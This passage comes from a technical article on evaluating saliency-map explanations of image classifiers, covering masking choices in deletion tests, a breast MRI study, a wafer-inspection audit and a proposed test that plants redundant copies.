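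2. Apply the layer's filters.
3. Mark each cell of the new grid as visible if at least one of the cells that fed into it was visible.
4. Repeat these steps at every layer.
5. At the final average pooling step, average over the visible cells only.

With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first reduced accuracy more than removing random patches, as it should. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.484 for salient patches and 0.577 for random ones.

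Step 5 makes keep-only tests harder to interpret. In the earlier average-pooling example, the window feature averaged 0.855 over 49 cells. If only the best window cell stays visible, the average rises to 5.0 (ignoring the slight growth of the visible area in step 3). So the tester should compare a kept region with other kept regions, not just with the full photograph.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues found that whether saliency maps look informative can depend on the choice of mask. They trained a transformer on 792 breast MRI scans to label each as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested it on another 116. The model processes each 3D scan as a series of 2D slices.

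The deletion tests used four masks: a black value lower than any in the test scans, a white value higher than any in them, each scan's minimum value, and attention masking. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, averaged over the three classes, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
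| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (two versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The saliency methods scored 0.346 to 0.358 with black masking, and random order scored 0.355. With attention masking, the methods scored 0.336 to 0.417 and random order scored 0.512. None of the methods' 95% confidence intervals overlapped with the interval for random order under attention masking.

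Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM scored almost the same with both masks. The score for the random order changed more, so black patches seem to have destroyed the network's confidence almost wherever they fell. All the black-masking scores are also close to 1/3, the average a three-class network would get if it gave the same probabilities for every masked scan. A tester who used only black masks might have blamed the maps or redundancy for a problem caused by the mask.

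The paper also gives scores of 0.445 and 0.447 for GMAR with attention masking, which conflict with the 0.412 in the table. Both scores are still better than random, but only just outside the confidence interval for random.

Insertion scores help check for redundancy, since a map that finds only one of several similar regions tends to score well on insertion and badly on deletion. Grad-SAM clearly beat random on deletion but scored only 0.525 on insertion, against 0.505 for random. Redundancy alone doesn't explain this reverse pattern. Grad-CAM did well on both, with an insertion score of 0.637.

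A map can also look wrong because it explains a different output from the one the test measures. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The map and the measured score should therefore refer to the same class.

The network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, and the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate network. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should reflect what a model does even when the model is wrong. That is fair, and low accuracy wouldn't explain why changing the mask altered the results so much. They didn't test removing regions together, so it is unclear how much redundancy the scans contain.

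### The wafer audit

A deletion curve can also be flat because the saliency method doesn't suit the network. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested networks that sort images of silicon wafers into nine classes, such as a scratch, a ring of faulty chips or no defect pattern. Each image shows which chips passed and which failed. These are the areas under the deletion curve for 198 wafers, where lower is better.

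| Network and its usual method | Usual method, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM did no better than random order on the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. RISE quickly lowered the same networks' confidence with the same fill, so neither redundancy, high confidence, nor a harmless mask can explain why Grad-CAM did worse. The most likely explanation is that Grad-CAM marked the wrong pixels. On ResNet18, its maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes.

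The vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, shows the effect of the pairing most directly. On this network, Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights through all the layers, scored 0.221, while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as random order.

RISE is an imperfect reference, however, because it builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero and may therefore favour pixels where zeros disrupt the network's prediction. The random order also removed scattered pixels, whereas the Grad-CAM maps highlight solid blobs.

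With blur, the ranking changed and ViT-Tiny lost its advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of faulty chips may leave enough of it visible for the classifier to use. This is the third cause in the table of rival causes.

The results also changed on photographs of industrial products, which the networks labelled as good or defective. RISE now did much worse than Grad-CAM, with DenseNet121 scoring 0.938 and 0.671 respectively (lower is better). The black holes left by removing regions may look like defects, which would help to keep the label "defective" whatever the tester removes.

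### Planting a known number of copies

One could test whether the five checks can detect redundancy by pasting a known number of copies of a decisive part into an image and seeing whether the checks recover that number.

1. Choose a part, such as a strip of airliner windows, and a photograph of a plane without it that the classifier doesn't label "airliner".
2. Paste the strip into one position at a time, and keep the positions where a single copy is enough for the label.
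3. Make versions with zero to four copies. Fill the unused positions with strips of bare fuselage, so that every version has the same number of pasted edges.
4. Give the images to a second tester, who runs the checks without knowing the number of copies.
5. Compare the estimates with the true numbers, using several masks.

If any one of the similar regions is enough to support the label, the label should change only when the last one is removed. Removing strips that contain none of these regions should have little effect. A large effect would reveal a false alarm caused by the mask or the pasted edges.

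Dividing the joint drop by the single drop gives the correct number of copies only if the copies contribute equally and their effects are additive. In the earlier network with maximum pooling, this method would estimate 45 copies (4.5/0.1) when there are four. Counting removals until the label changes is more reliable there if the classifier is close to monotonic.

A brief literature search found no published test that counts planted copies in this way. The search did not cover multiple-instance learning, which often deals with images where one positive region is enough for the label.

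Several tests come close to telling redundancy from a wrong explanation or a faulty mask. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) adds letters and boxes to images and assigns labels by a known rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes geometric shapes onto busy *Where's Waldo?* scenes. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) pairs artificial data with models whose inner workings are known, including models with interacting features.

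*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-generated birds for which the researchers know every set of parts that is enough to identify the species. But its score for finding these parts compares an explanation only with the set it overlaps most, so an explanation that finds just one of several sufficient sets can get a full score.

*ConEx* (2026) still uses single removal as a benchmark. It scores an explanation by comparing its ranking of a bird's parts with the drop in the logit when each part is removed alone. If two parts can replace each other, both drops may be near zero, and an explanation that correctly marks both as important can get a lower score.

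Natural photographs can also contain copies, but there is no known correct explanation to compare against. *What Pixels Are Enough?* shows fourteen photographs with several similar objects, such as strawberries or monitors. Its method usually keeps one or a few of them, which suggests redundancy but doesn't show how many of the objects would each be enough alone.

Planting copies in training images has a different problem, because the network may not learn to use them all. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, objects in the centre and at the edge of each image were both relevant to the label, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the edge objects. A check that found only those objects would have described the network correctly, even though it missed half of what the researchers had planted.

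Setting the weights by hand avoids this. The main network in *AttributionLab* counts the pixels of each colour, so every coloured pixel matters and no patch is redundant. With a small change, it could be used for counting copies. If each planted patch had 100 pixels and the network capped its count at 100, any one patch would give the full score, and the correct count of copies would be the number of patches.
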